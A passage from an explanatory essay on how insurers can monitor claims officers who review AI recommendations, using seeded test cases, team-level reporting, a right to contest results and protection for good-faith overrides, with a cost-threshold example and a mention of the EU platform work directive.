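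Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British mesothelioma cases when nobody can tell which part of an arrangement caused the harm. The workers in those cases had developed this cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover full damages from any one employer. Proportional liability could spread blame more fairly among a developer, an insurer and an officer, but a victim may care more about finding one party that can pay, which will hardly ever be the officer.

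### Safeguards compared

No single safeguard deals with stress, misuse and unfair blame together, and each one costs the employer something.

| Safeguard | What it protects the operator from | What the employer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Team-level reporting | Personal blame for conditions she can't change | The ability to find one officer who misses nearly everything |
| Separation from discipline | Fear that any missed test could cost her job | A quick way to remove somebody who can't do the work |
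| Limits on use | Later use of her scores for pay, redundancies or action against organisers | Information that it might find convenient |
| A right to contest | Wrong answer keys and unexplained scores | Staff time, and the secrecy of any seeded case she disputes |
| Protection for good-faith overrides | Punishment for a reasonable doubt that turns out to be mistaken | Some needless rejections |

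Team-level reporting and limits on use are the easiest to enforce, because the employer can build them into the software. If managers can't open individual scores, they can't use them in a redundancy round. Keeping monitoring separate from discipline depends more on trust, because an officer can't know why her manager passed her over for promotion.

An insurer could combine these safeguards by releasing information in stages. The officer would see her own results immediately. Her manager would see only team totals, broken down by queue length and type of claim. Somebody outside her line of management could open her named score only if it stayed below the threshold over enough cases to be reliable. In the airport data, that took several hundred cases. That person would first check her working conditions and then offer her a new test with adequate time. This would identify the officer who misses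 everything without letting managers continuously track everyone else's individual results.

Monitoring can't be completely separated from discipline. If an officer still misses most errors despite training, a short queue and a good screen, the insurer has to move her to other work to protect its customers. She may well experience that as a punishment. The insurer can at least tell her before the programme starts that this could happen, and reserve dismissal for deliberate misconduct, much as the pilots' reporting scheme does.

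Giving officers the right to contest results also improves the test. If several officers dispute the same seeded case and an independent expert agrees with them, the insurer should remove that case from everyone's score. The insurer also has to retire any case that officers dispute, because they will have seen the answer, so it needs a steady supply of new cases.

Protection for overrides matters most for safety. Suppose that a missed error costs ten times as much as a needless rejection. An officer should then reject a recommendation whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1 in 11, because at that point the expected costs are equal:

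10 × 1/11 = 1 × 10/11

The operator is right to reject every recommendation that is just doubtful enough to warrant it, even though ten out of eleven of those rejections will turn out to be needless. A manager who reprimands her for each needless rejection will teach her to approve such claims.

The EU already protects one group of overseers in this way. Its 2024 directive on platform work requires platforms to give the people who oversee automated decisions about workers the authority to override those decisions, and forbids platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for exercising that role. Member states must put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers businesses such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms, so it wouldn't protect an insurer's claims officer, but an insurer could copy the rule into her contract.

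A rule that protects good-faith rejections needs a limit, or an officer could reject every recommendation and claim good faith. The insurer can set one by adding test cases in which the AI's recommendation is known to be correct, and measuring how often she rejects sound advice over hundreds of claims. It can then discuss her general threshold for rejecting recommendations with her, without treating any single rejection as an offence.
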